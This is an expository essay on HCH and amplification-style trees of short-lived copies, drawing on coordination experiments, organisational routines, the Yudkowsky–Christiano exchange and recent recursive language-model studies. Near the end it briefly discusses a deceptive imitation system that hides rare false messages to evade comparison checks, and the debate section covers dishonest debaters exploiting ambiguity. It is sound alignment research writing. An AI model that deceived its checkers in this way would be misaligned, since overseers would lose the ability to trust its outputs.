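Groups can also develop conventions that work well until the groups have to cooperate. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer tested this with pairs of students who each had the same 16 pictures of offices. One student, the "manager", had to get the other to pick out eight of them in the right order. Both earned more if they finished faster.

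Over 20 rounds, the average time fell from 249 seconds to 48 as the pairs invented short names for the pictures. One pair started with a long description of three people looking at charts on two computers and eventually just said "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same picture "Guy hunching". A third pair named a different picture after a professor whose class they were both taking, so the name meant nothing to anyone who didn't know him.

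The researchers then merged pairs. For ten more rounds, one student managed both her old partner and a student from another pair. The average time rose from 52 seconds in the last five rounds before the merger to 111 in the first five after it, then fell only to 61 in the final five. The initial rise occurred in all 11 sessions. Even the manager's old partner slowed down, because he had to wait through explanations meant for the newcomer. In five other sessions, groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs, so having a third member probably didn't cause the delay.

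Before the merger, the students estimated how long the merged group would take. They could see how fast both pairs had been and could win money for an accurate estimate. Their average estimate was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86, so they expected only about half of the slowdown. Afterwards, the newcomers rated their new manager's ability at 4.8 out of 9, compared with 6.7 for their old partner. The manager's old partners also rated her above the newcomers, although they recognised that the newcomers had the harder job.

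The students spoke the same language, looked at the same pictures and all earned more by finishing quickly. If someone in their position underestimates the trouble that different conventions cause, a root copy may also be too confident that its branches' answers fit together. But copies should differ less than strangers do, and a copy with fifteen minutes has little time to invent private names.

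The students could hear when something had gone wrong, but someone who reads only the answer "$9,000" can't tell whether anything has. A manager and a newcomer spent nearly a minute on a picture that one knew by its coffee mugs and the other by a cupboard at the back. Weber and Camerer therefore measured how much time people lose while sorting out different conventions, not how often the differences cause mistakes that nobody notices.

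### Choosing where to split

Programmers face a similar problem when several people write parts of one program. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways to divide a small indexing program. The program takes each line of text and moves its words one at a time from the front to the back, so "lead pipe law" also produces "pipe law lead" and "law lead pipe". It then sorts all the versions alphabetically.

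The obvious way to divide this work is by step, with one module (a part that a programmer can write separately) to read the text, another to shift the words, another to sort the lines and another to print them. Every module then depends on how the computer stores the lines, so a programmer who changes the storage has to change them all.

In the alternative Parnas preferred, only one module handles storage. Any other module can request, say, the third letter of the second word on line 40 without depending on where that letter is stored. A module's interface consists of the requests it accepts and the replies it returns. Parnas advised programmers to first list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then design each module to hide one of those decisions from the rest.

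The root copy split its question by step, into a count, a price and the cost of disruption. Where a pipe ends affects both the count and the price, so two branches had to decide this separately. If one branch had been responsible for the whole cost of the pipe work, its top copy could have settled where a pipe ends before asking anyone else. That branch might still have chosen the wrong definition, but it would have reported either $200 million or $495 million, rather than the meaningless $360 million that comes from multiplying 40,000 by $9,000.

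But the root copy has to split the question before it knows which decisions affect each other, as with the street closures. Parnas had an easier task because he was dividing a program that he thought one good programmer could write in a week or two.

Wentworth's essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* uses "interface" more broadly, for anything that translates between two ways of organising something. He borrows an example from the designer Don Norman, whose refrigerator had one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "refrigerator". One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so turning either one changed the temperature of both, although the labels suggest that each control affects only one. If two copies each adjusted one control to get its own compartment right, each would upset the other's work.

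Wentworth also describes a designer asking an engineer to move part of a web page to the top and leave everything else where it was. The engineer said this was impossible, and they argued for about half an hour. The designer's software built pages from the bottom up, so adding something at the top moved nothing else. The engineer's software built them from the top down, so everything else had to move. Two copies of one person could have the same argument if one had been using only the designer's software and the other only the engineer's.

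The designer and the engineer at least knew that they didn't understand each other. Wentworth warns that problems can also go unnoticed when both sides wrongly think they have been clear. He argues that large organisations therefore highly value people who can work across departments. In a tree, any copy could do this job, but it would first have to learn the assumptions made in each branch.

### Ambiguity in debates

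In late 2019, researchers at OpenAI found that people could defend false conclusions by switching between two meanings of a word. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about tricky physics problems in which one debater defended the right answer and another a wrong one. A judge who didn't know the subject then had ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. Debaters had to fit each argument into 250 characters, which left little room to define their terms.

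One of the problems involved an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub doesn't overflow, because the air no longer takes up space below the waterline. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true.

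Two honest copies could produce the same false conclusion by accident. Suppose the root copy asks one of them whether the iceberg displaces more water after the air escapes. That copy takes "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone and says yes. The root copy asks the other whether the tub overflows if the iceberg displaces more water. That copy takes "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air together and also says yes. The root copy combines the answers and concludes that the tub overflows.

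The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from just after she wrote the claim. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will challenge, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. The question and answer are limited to 200 characters each. The debater can do this about ten times, with a new copy each time, and show the judge the most useful answer.

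If the copies all say that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater can show that the overflow doesn't follow. If they give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction. If they say "only the ice" 80% of the time, ten answers have about an 89% chance of including both meanings. At 95%, the chance falls to about 40%, but the honest debater can usually rely on that answer.

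Barnes and colleagues also showed that, in theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. They reported that it also seemed to help in practice, but gave no success rates.

Since nobody can copy real debaters, the researchers suggested ways to imitate copying. In one, a debater's partner waits outside the room, then reads only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question. The researchers had not tested this version.

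They also worried about how AI systems would behave under these rules, because a dishonest debater would want to match her own copies while surprising her opponent, also a copy of her. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Any reasoning that leads one player to choose rock is also available to the other team. They thought the game had no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the players chose, at least one would gain by switching. Copies that are all trying to help don't have this problem, since they gain nothing by surprising each other.

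Before honest copies in a tree can clear up the ambiguity, one of them has to suspect that "$9,000" could mean two things. In a debate, an opponent who knows where the flaw is has every reason to ask about it. Once the root copy suspects the ambiguity, it could send the pricing question to a new copy and ask whether the price includes the householder's part, but mentioning that part might change how the new copy reads the question. Strong HCH avoids this by letting the root copy ask the copy that worked out the price.

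### The cost of keeping branches consistent

The root copy can try to prevent the problem by attaching a shared statement of assumptions to every question. It might tell the other copies to count whole lines from the main to the house and use today's prices. A 60-word statement takes a minute and a half to type and 15 seconds to read. In the tree of 88,573 copies, the reading takes about 370 hours in total, less than 2% of all the work. If the statement raised each of 20 branches' chance of choosing the intended meaning from 95% to 99.5%, the chance that all of them chose it would rise from 36% to about 90%. But the statement covers only points that the root copy foresaw, and any mistake in it reaches every branch.

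A reconciling copy could also read the branches' answers and look for conflicts. If each of 20 branches sends a 50-word answer and a 50-word list of its assumptions, the reconciling copy needs a little over eight minutes to read them all. With many more branches, there would be too much for one copy to read. Each of the 190 pairs of branches could instead go to a separate copy, for a total of about 48 hours of work.

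After a conflict is found, someone still has to fix it. If the contractors' quotes list the two parts of the line separately, the price can be corrected quickly. Otherwise, the pricing branch may have to start again, which in the ten-level tree would take another 7,400 hours of work and make the root copy wait for the whole branch a second time.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
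| Shared statement | 90 seconds of the root copy's time and 15 seconds for every other copy | Anything the root copy didn't foresee |
| Cross-examination | Up to ten copies, or two and a half hours of work, for each point | Ambiguities that nobody suspects |
| Reconciling copy | About eight minutes of reading for 20 branches, plus any repeated work | Assumptions that nobody wrote down and mistakes that every branch shares |

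The root copy would write a better statement if it knew what the branches were likely to find. Before asking its three questions, it could have one copy per question spend 15 minutes looking at the material and report only the assumptions needed to answer. The three copies would do 45 minutes of work in total, but they would work in parallel and delay the root copy by only 15. One copy would probably mention that the records stop at the property line, and another that the contractors quote for whole lines. The root copy could then choose one meaning before thousands of copies relied on it. It would still miss ambiguities that appear only deeper in the work, such as whether to count a pipe that the city has already half replaced.

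## Work without memory or routines

A water department that has replaced pipes for ten years would avoid many of these ambiguities without having to foresee them. Perhaps its engineers once priced a job from records that stop at the property line, lost money on it, and changed their form so that contractors now quote for each side separately. A tree of short-lived copies has no such form, and a copy that discovers the problem is gone before the next job begins.

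### Where organisations keep what they know

Organisations keep some of their knowledge in records, such as maps, contracts and minutes, and much of the rest in routines. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared routines to genes, because firms pass them on and the environment selects among them. Before a crew digs up a street, for example, a clerk sends the plans to the gas company, which marks its pipes on the road. The clerk may not know why she sends them, and the routine continues after she retires.

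Routines reduce how much people have to think. The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called an activity routinised once people respond to a familiar situation in a fixed way, without searching for a response.

Organisations also depend on people knowing who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory and studied it in couples. If one partner remembers when the car insurance runs out and the other remembers the relatives' birthdays, neither has to remember both, as long as each knows what to ask the other.

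### Routines in a card game

For *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan (1994) watched routines form as pairs of people played a card game in a laboratory. The game uses six cards, the red and black 2, 3 and 4. Each player holds one card, two lie face up on the board and two lie face down. One of the face-up positions is the Target, and the pair completes a hand by getting the red 2 there. On each turn, a player swaps their card for one on the board or passes. One player may swap with the Target only if the two cards have the same colour, and the other only if they have the same number. The players can't talk or see each other's cards.

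If the Target is the black 4, the number player can replace it with the red 4, and the colour player can then replace the red 4 with the red 2. Alternatively, the colour player can replace the black 4 with the black 2, and the number player can then replace the black 2 with the red 2. Which way is quicker depends on where the cards are. Each move costs the pair money, so both players gain from finding the quicker way.

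A session has 40 hands and a limit of 40 minutes. Egidi and Narduzzo, in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, report that Cohen and Bacdayan found statistically significant evidence of all four signs of a routine that they looked for. Pairs repeated the same sequences of moves, played faster and more reliably, and sometimes used a sequence that didn't suit the cards. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each player stores her part of the routine in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which works more or less automatically and is hard to put into words.

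The six cards can be dealt in 720 ways, so nobody could memorise a sequence of moves for each deal. Egidi (1994), *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs and found that players remember a few simple rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". They rebuild the sequence from these rules as they play, and neither player needs to know the whole plan. A few rules would fit easily into a written message, but players can only write down rules they know they follow, and Egidi's experiment couldn't show whether they were aware of theirs.

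In a later experiment, Egidi and Narduzzo trained one group on deals that suited the first way of reaching the red 2 and another group on deals that suited the second. Both groups then played the same random deals, but each still favoured the method it had learned first. Some players used that method on every hand, even when the other would have taken fewer moves.

Copies that started afresh on each hand would not get stuck like this, but they would never get past the slow early stage. Many players had settled on fixed rules by about the middle of the session, which is 20 minutes in at one hand a minute. A copy with 15 minutes would have ended by then.

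### Groups that trained together

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone worked in same-gender groups of three. Those who had trained in a group stayed with it, while the others joined people they hadn't trained with. Each group recalled the procedure, then built a radio.

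The groups that had trained together remembered more and built better radios. Liang and colleagues studied videotapes of the sessions to find out why. They looked for signs of transactive memory, such as members specialising in different parts of the procedure, working together smoothly and trusting each other's knowledge of radios. They also considered other social explanations, but concluded that transactive memory was the main reason for the difference.

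In their review of later research, Lewis and Herndon (2011) say that laboratory and field studies have consistently linked transactive memory to better group performance. The field studies are harder to interpret because members of a group that works well may stay together longer and so get to know one another better.

### What copies can do without, and what they can't

Copies of one person start with the same knowledge, so they don't have to learn which of them knows what or whose memory to trust. Nelson and Winter also described routines as a truce, because routines stop people with different interests from reopening old disputes. Copies with the same goal don't need routines for that purpose.

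Copies begin to differ once one has read the city's records and another has read the contractors' quotes. In weak HCH, nobody can go back and ask either copy for more information.

Copies also repeat each other's work. Suppose a crew has one-metre and two-metre sections of pipe, and the root copy has to work out how many different orders of sections would fill a 40-metre trench. The last section is either one metre long, which leaves 39 metres to fill, or two metres long, which leaves 38. The answer for 40 metres is therefore the answer for 39 plus the answer for 38. If each copy splits its question this way until the remaining length is one metre or zero, the tree needs 331,160,281 copies. Yet there are only 41 different questions, one for each length from 0 to 40, and one person who wrote down each answer could finish them all in an afternoon.

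Repeating a mistake does more harm than repeating a calculation. Suppose 1,000 copies in different branches face the same kind of problem, and the obvious way to split it fails after ten minutes. All 1,000 will probably try it, because they think alike, and each will have five minutes left to try something else. In a company, the first few people to fail would warn the rest. A copy may not find out that it failed, because the flaw might appear only when another copy several levels above combines its answer with others.

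Some knowledge also takes longer than one lifetime to acquire at all, however well the copies avoid repeating themselves.

### Many small agents and one large understanding

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a criticism of Christiano's approach by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, together with Christiano's replies. Christiano had challenged him to name a bottleneck that a system built this way couldn't get past. Yudkowsky imagined copies of an agent that is clever but has learned only arithmetic. Each copy runs for no more than a day in total, just long enough to understand algebra. He asked how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization.

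Hessian-free optimization is a method for training neural networks. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the network's error changes as its settings change. For a network with a million settings, the table would have a trillion entries, so the method uses the information in it without writing it out. Yudkowsky admitted that the method was out of date, but he wanted an example with no simple everyday comparison. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he didn't think any such picture would let someone without calculus use the method in a design. Even if one existed, he thought that person would be very unlikely to invent it.

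He ruled out in advance a solution in which copies carry out the steps of a Turing machine that runs some other intelligent program, as they do in Hubinger's later proofs. Each copy would then be like an immortal dog trained to operate the machine, and the intelligence would come from the program.

Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese characters and produces sensible replies. Yudkowsky pointed out that the man can't get the room to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what any of the messages mean. Similarly, if no copy understands Hessian-free optimization, no copy can tell whether the tree is using it for good or for harm. This is a problem for safety as well as ability, because even if every copy wants the right outcome, that helps only with the parts of the work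 that some copy understands.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming a system must be safe if its parts are. He thought harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimization, meaning a search for whatever scores best on some measure. He planned to start with weak agents that don't do that kind of optimization, combine them into more capable ones without introducing it, and repeat the process. He agreed that well-meaning copies could carry out a harmful search without realising it, and that his plan would then have failed.

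He also agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. But he expected people to eventually reach good enough answers, even if each person had only a short time. He wanted to run the experiment to find out about the bottleneck. He thought a system could do things he considered even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization, although inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He said the dispute was about how far thinking can be split up, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

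Part of the difficulty Yudkowsky raises comes from his choice of agent. Copies of a mathematician would already know calculus and might need only a few hours to understand the method. But they would face the same difficulty with ideas further beyond what she already knows. If an idea takes 100 hours to absorb, 400 copies with fifteen minutes each can all start learning it, but none will finish.

Human organisations also do things that no member fully understands. Nobody could design a whole airliner alone, but the people who design its wings may have spent years learning about wings. Airliners are therefore evidence that people can combine many kinds of understanding, but not that they can build any one kind through fifteen-minute pieces of work.

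### The hardest exercise in the book

A more practical test is to give people the hardest exercise in a textbook none of them has read, with fifteen minutes each. A 500-page book with 400 words a page takes about 14 hours to read, so 56 people would have to split it, reading about nine pages each.

They could look up the unfamiliar words in the exercise, but textbook definitions build on one another. Suppose each definition has 20 words, and three of those are technical terms with their own 20-word definitions. If those definitions use only ordinary words, the first definition takes 77 words in plain language, because 17 of its words stay and each of the other three becomes 20. With four layers instead of one, the plain version has 2,300 words, and with five it has 6,917, almost twice what a person can read in fifteen minutes. A student who has worked through the book reads the same definition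 in five seconds, because she already thinks of each term as a single idea.

The group could avoid writing everything out in full. One person could ask whether an object has a certain property, and another could check the definition without explaining it to the first. If the solution combines two of the book's 500 theorems, 124,750 people could each examine one pair. Even combinations of three would need only about 21 million people, a small number for a tree. But each person would have to understand the theorems well enough to recognise a promising combination, which is what the student spent months learning.

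Nobody has run the test at anything like this size. One researcher who discussed Ought's work thought Ought chose such difficult tasks because success would help show that the approach was safe. He thought a small group would need extra tricks, such as storing strategies that had worked or having software split some of the questions.

### A manual in place of experience

The person in the tree could have instructions to follow. Saunders argued for picturing HCH as a worker who has carefully studied a manual on how to split questions, rather than a crowd worker who receives a question with no preparation. A team of researchers writes the manual, tests it on similar people and monitors the worker's answers, so the team has a good idea of what he will do. Saunders compared this to translation, where someone can train a person to translate any ten-word sentence even though nobody could write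 down translations of them all.

He was mainly concerned with safety, because an unprepared worker might hand control to a harmful process. But a manual can also replace some of an organisation's memory. It can list ways of splitting a question that have failed before, or include an instruction for each copy to state which side of the property line its answer covers.

At 240 words a minute, a copy needs seven and a half minutes to read 1,800 words of the manual, which is half of a fifteen-minute life. If the person studies the manual before being copied, the copies spend no time on it. She can also practise for weeks and learn skills she couldn't write down. If Cohen and Bacdayan are right that people store routines in procedural memory, practice before copying should preserve a routine much better than a page of instructions would.

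Wei Dai objected that relying on a manual loses one of the attractions of Christiano's approach. Some people liked the approach because the system would learn to reason as people do, so researchers wouldn't have to find and solve every important problem of reasoning beforehand. If the worker only applies a manual, its writers have to find and solve those problems first. Saunders partly accepted the point, but said that a person can still correct for things the manual leaves out. For example, a person can understand a question with a typing error, where a fixed table of responses would fail.

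Another commenter worried that, as in Chinese whispers, each worker would understand the words slightly differently and the errors would add up. Saunders suggested putting definitions and examples in the manual. Copies of one person would have less of this problem from the start.

A shared manual would save far more effort in a tree than in a company because, as Shah noted, copies need to work out a protocol only once. If the protocol takes ten hours to learn, training 88,573 employees takes about 886,000 hours, or more than 440 working years, while training one person before copying them takes ten hours.

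But Shah's optimism about teams of his own copies depended on the copies having time to get used to the protocol and adapt it. The card players also needed practice together before they could coordinate their moves. The person could practise with other copies before the final copying, if somebody knows what kind of work to practise for. A protocol she perfects on transport budgets may suit a mathematical conjecture badly, and Egidi and Narduzzo's players show that people can keep using a method long after it no longer suits the task.

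### Storing answers

A manual contains only what people knew before the tree started. The tree could keep what copies learn along the way by storing every question with its answer and letting each copy search these records before asking a new question. In the trench example, this would reduce the number of copies from 331 million to 41.

A copy can search a large store of answers quickly. Suppose the store holds a million answers, and each page of its index has ten headings and 100 words. A copy can reach any answer by reading six pages, which takes two and a half minutes. However, it has to choose the right heading each time, and the same question may be stored under different wording. A stored answer may also have lost its context. For example, an earlier copy may have worked out the price of replacing one pipe for a job with no deadline. A later copy that finds only "$9,000" may use it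 for a ten-year programme.

A mistake in a stored answer can spread to every copy that uses it. If 1,000 copies each work out a fact with an independent 1% chance of error, about ten will be wrong and the others can outvote them. If all 1,000 use one stored answer, there is a 1% chance that all of them are wrong. A stored misleading argument could also reach every branch directly, instead of having to pass up through one reader after another. Checking an answer several times before storing it would reduce both risks, except where the copies all tend to make the same mistake.

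Copies could also leave notes. A commenter on a proposal to imitate alignment researchers imagined a researcher who repeatedly wakes up on the same day, with a written record of all her earlier work but no memory of doing it. If she works for eight hours and adds 1,000 words to the record each time, after 115 repetitions reading it would take all eight hours. She could rewrite the record to keep it short, but she would have to choose what to leave out without knowing what she will need later.

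The defender of HCH who wanted copies to spend most of their effort checking and organising also hoped that useful reference texts would accumulate. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do this work too. He thought designing good incentives, monitoring the work and training people to reason well were about as hard as the alignment problem the tree was meant to solve.

### Copies that stay, and training between rounds

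Strong HCH lets an asker return to a copy that has already read the records. Yudkowsky recalled Christiano describing people who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the overall picture. A phone number labeled "knows the records for the oldest streets" is a simple form of transactive memory.

A lasting copy is useful only while it has time left. If it has fifteen minutes and spends twelve studying the records, it can answer three one-minute questions. If someone could copy it again at the twelfth minute, a thousand askers could share what it knows. Each new copy would have three minutes left, but none would know more about the records than one person can learn in twelve minutes.

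Keeping copies also brings back some of the problems of real organisations. Wentworth noted that once askers can call the same copy repeatedly, selection works much as it does in an ordinary economy. Askers return to copies whose answers impress them, so those copies gain influence whether or not their answers are right.

In iterated amplification, retraining acts as another kind of memory, because each new team starts with better helpers. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that it doesn't matter if one round's tree fails at an important problem, as long as the next round's tree does better. Another suggested that the system could answer familiar questions immediately and consult another level of copies only for unfamiliar ones. This resembles a routine in March and Simon's sense, because the system no longer searches for an answer it has learned.

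Yudkowsky doubted that such improvement would continue without an outside measure of success. The Go program AlphaGo improved by repeatedly learning from its own search, but it had such a measure because the rules of Go determine who has won. He contrasted AlphaGo with a network that chooses better moves when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. If new networks learn to predict the result of that longer run and continue from there, they will reach that point sooner, but the process has no way to measure whether their play is still improving. A tree that splits economic questions badly could likewise learn to reproduce its bad splits faster. Christiano again answered that a person's thinking will eventually lead to good enough conclusions.

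Retraining also doesn't give the person in charge of the team more time. By the tenth round her helpers may know calculus, but she still has only fifteen minutes to understand what they tell her.

### A society instead of a tree

Wentworth imagined that in a tree made of copies of himself, the copies would politely refuse to take part. He thought that if they were left to organise themselves, they would form many small teams that work in person and exchange ideas between teams on internet forums. They would offer rewards for solving problems, and independent contractors would compete for the rewards. He expected this simulated society to do fine. Its members could learn who knows what, as the radio groups did, and spend months on an idea if necessary. Yudkowsky also thought that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, though it might still go wrong as a civilisation.

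Wentworth didn't fully trust his picture. He suspected that most people think a bureaucracy or society of their own copies would work better than existing ones, and that most of them are wrong. Another commenter thought strong HCH could support such a society in principle, but only if every copy reliably passed on the right pointers. He didn't think anyone could count on that.

The main obstacle is the cost of training data, which is why copies have short lives in the first place. Ten people working for a year provide about 20,000 hours, which could produce:

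| Length of each life | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80,000 |
| One working day | 2,500 |
| One working month | 125 |
| One working year | 10 |

Yudkowsky understood Christiano to have ruled out even lives of a month for this reason.

A longer life also gives an imitator more to reproduce. Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming her. For example, people are far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. He thought even an AI that could faithfully imitate people of below-average intelligence for one day would be very powerful, and therefore dangerous if its makers couldn't already trust it. Christiano agreed that his approach couldn't rely on perfect imitation, and hoped imperfect copies would make mistakes without becoming harmful.

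Checking the imitations takes longer too. Christiano once suggested training a million different systems to predict what the person would do, then comparing them with the real person to eliminate any that gave false predictions. Yudkowsky considered a deceptive system that gives each of its false messages only a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. One comparison would reveal almost nothing about it. He estimated that reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it would take about 7 million comparisons, then doubled that because some of the million systems would get lucky. Each comparison requires a person to think for a day, so 14 million comparisons would take about 56,000 working years. If each person thought for a working month instead, the comparisons would take more than a million working years.

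Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad system. Even with his method, testing an imitation of a month's work would mean waiting a month for the person to finish. By 2018 he preferred other ways of making systems reliable.

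## Trees built from language models

Unlike a person, a language model can be copied, so researchers can build a tree from as many copies as they can pay for. The copies share their training and, if the researchers wish, their instructions. Each starts with no information about the others' work except the text it receives. The tree can still lose context, mix up assumptions and repeat work, but differences in programming skill can't be the cause, as they were in Ought's relay.

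Models can also read far more than people. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, accepts up to 272,000 tokens at once, or roughly 200,000 words, compared with the 3,600 words a person can read in fifteen minutes. But Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, found that a model's answers get steeply worse as the text it is given gets longer. A copy may therefore receive a fact and still fail to use it. Models also choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. And models sometimes make mistakes that no careful person would.

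Some designs come very close to weak HCH. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a model that opens a separate workspace for each subproblem, solves it there or calls further copies, and returns only the answer. The active copy sees only its own workspace.

### Early trees

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, used a tree to summarise whole novels. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries until one covered the whole book. People could supervise the work quickly without having read the book. The results were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written summaries for only about 5% of books. The model wrote each higher-level summary using only the summaries below it, so it could not recover an early detail that they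 had left out but that mattered later, like the snow in the detective story that Verroios and Bernstein used.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared three ways of reasoning on four question-answering tasks. The model could reason step by step, write and answer sub-questions in one continuous text, or answer each sub-question in isolation. Answering in isolation produced the most faithful reasoning, meaning that the written steps best reflected how the model reached its answer, but it also produced the worst answers. Using one continuous text ranked second on both measures. Since both sub-question methods split the question, the context that isolation removes probably explains some of the difference between them, though the experiment used only one model.

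### A million self-contained steps

Later researchers split a task into far more pieces. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Models working alone had usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

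In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave every move to new copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replied with the next move and the resulting position. New copies kept voting on each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

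If a single copy is right with probability p, and the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose each copy is right 99.9% of the time and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. With one vote per move, the chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises it to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. In the actual run, the copies made every move correctly.

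The formula also assumes that copies of a model make mistakes independently, which may not be true. In a test on 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two separate runs. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if mistakes were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues removed some of the shared mistakes by discarding replies that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from copies whose reasoning had gone wrong.

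They also calculated the cost of having each copy make more than one move. Two copies rarely both complete a long sequence without a mistake, so the voting soon becomes expensive. By their formula, with one mistake per 1,000 moves, the puzzle costs about twice as much if each copy makes 1,000 moves and more than 10,000 times as much if each makes 10,000.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the position of the disks contains everything a copy needs to know about earlier moves. The researchers also supplied the strategy, which comes close to the arrangement Yudkowsky had ruled out, where each copy carries out one step of a program someone else has written. Meyerson and colleagues said they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not devise one. They left open whether some important problems can't be broken down this way, or can be but nobody can find how in a reasonable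 time.

### Access to the whole text

Most tasks require more background than the positions of 20 disks. Zhang and colleagues let copies consult a text without receiving all of it. They stored the text in a programming environment and gave the root copy only the text's length, its opening words and instructions for accessing the rest. The root then wrote short programs that searched the text, cut it into pieces and sent the pieces to other copies. This setup is a working version of the pointers in strong HCH.

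They tested GPT-5 on four tasks, with GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model, in the positions below the root. The tasks were answering questions about program code, answering questions from 1,000 documents, sorting the entries of a long list into categories, and finding pairs of entries that satisfy some condition. They also ran a version in which the root could search the text with programs but could not call any other copies:

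| Task | GPT-5 alone | Programs, no copies | One level of copies | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Sorting a list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Finding pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The first two tasks often involved more text than GPT-5 could accept, and access to the full text accounts for nearly all of the improvement. An ordinary coding agent that could search the 1,000 documents as a file scored 94.0 (all scores are out of 100), slightly more than any of the trees.

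The copies made a larger difference on the other two tasks. A program can't reliably classify sentences by category, so without copies the root had to rely on keywords. With them, it could have copies classify each entry separately and then use a program to compare the results. A copy can classify an entry without seeing the rest of the list, so these questions were also largely self-contained. The pair-finding test had only 20 questions, so the exact gain from extra levels is uncertain.

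Zhang and colleagues also tried summarising the text repeatedly until it fit in the model's context window. This method scored 70.5 on the document task and 46.0 on the sorting task, but only 0.1 on the pair-finding task, where almost any detail could matter. A weaker model wrote the summaries, which may explain part of the gap.

### When splitting saves more context than it loses

A single copy can also lose context by overlooking part of a long text. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares this loss with the loss at handoffs between copies. In the paper's model, splitting a task is worthwhile once the errors avoided by giving each copy a shorter text outweigh the errors added when copies report to one another.

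Suppose a single copy of a language model finds the important fact in a long report 80% of the time. Copies that each read one section find it 95% of the time, but a tenth of what they find never reaches the root. The tree then succeeds 85.5% of the time, which is better than the single copy. If the report is shorter and the single copy finds the fact 92% of the time, the tree does worse. Anchan and Sen measured both kinds of loss, in reading and in passing findings up the tree, on a ledger-reconciliation task. They argue that researchers have reached opposite conclusions about such systems partly because they modelled different bottlenecks.

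Checking can also reduce the loss. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) counted how often models failed to use something they had already established and now needed. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% in the baseline runs. Splitting the work without checking it brought little or no improvement, as the rate was 24.1% when several copies worked separately and the system just joined their reports. It fell to 8.3% when a coordinating copy divided the work and checked the reports.

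### Finding the split

Zhang and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on long problems made of steps that depend on each other. In one version the root copy had to decide for itself how to split the problem. In another, the researchers gave it hints about how to do so. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Tree without hints | Tree with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
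| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, the tree did much worse than the model alone until someone specified how to split the work. The same model did every part of the task in both versions, so the failures came largely from how it had divided the problem. This supports Wentworth's view that finding a good division is a large part of the difficulty. The gains in chess and logic are harder to interpret because only the tree could run programs.

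### Conflicting assumptions

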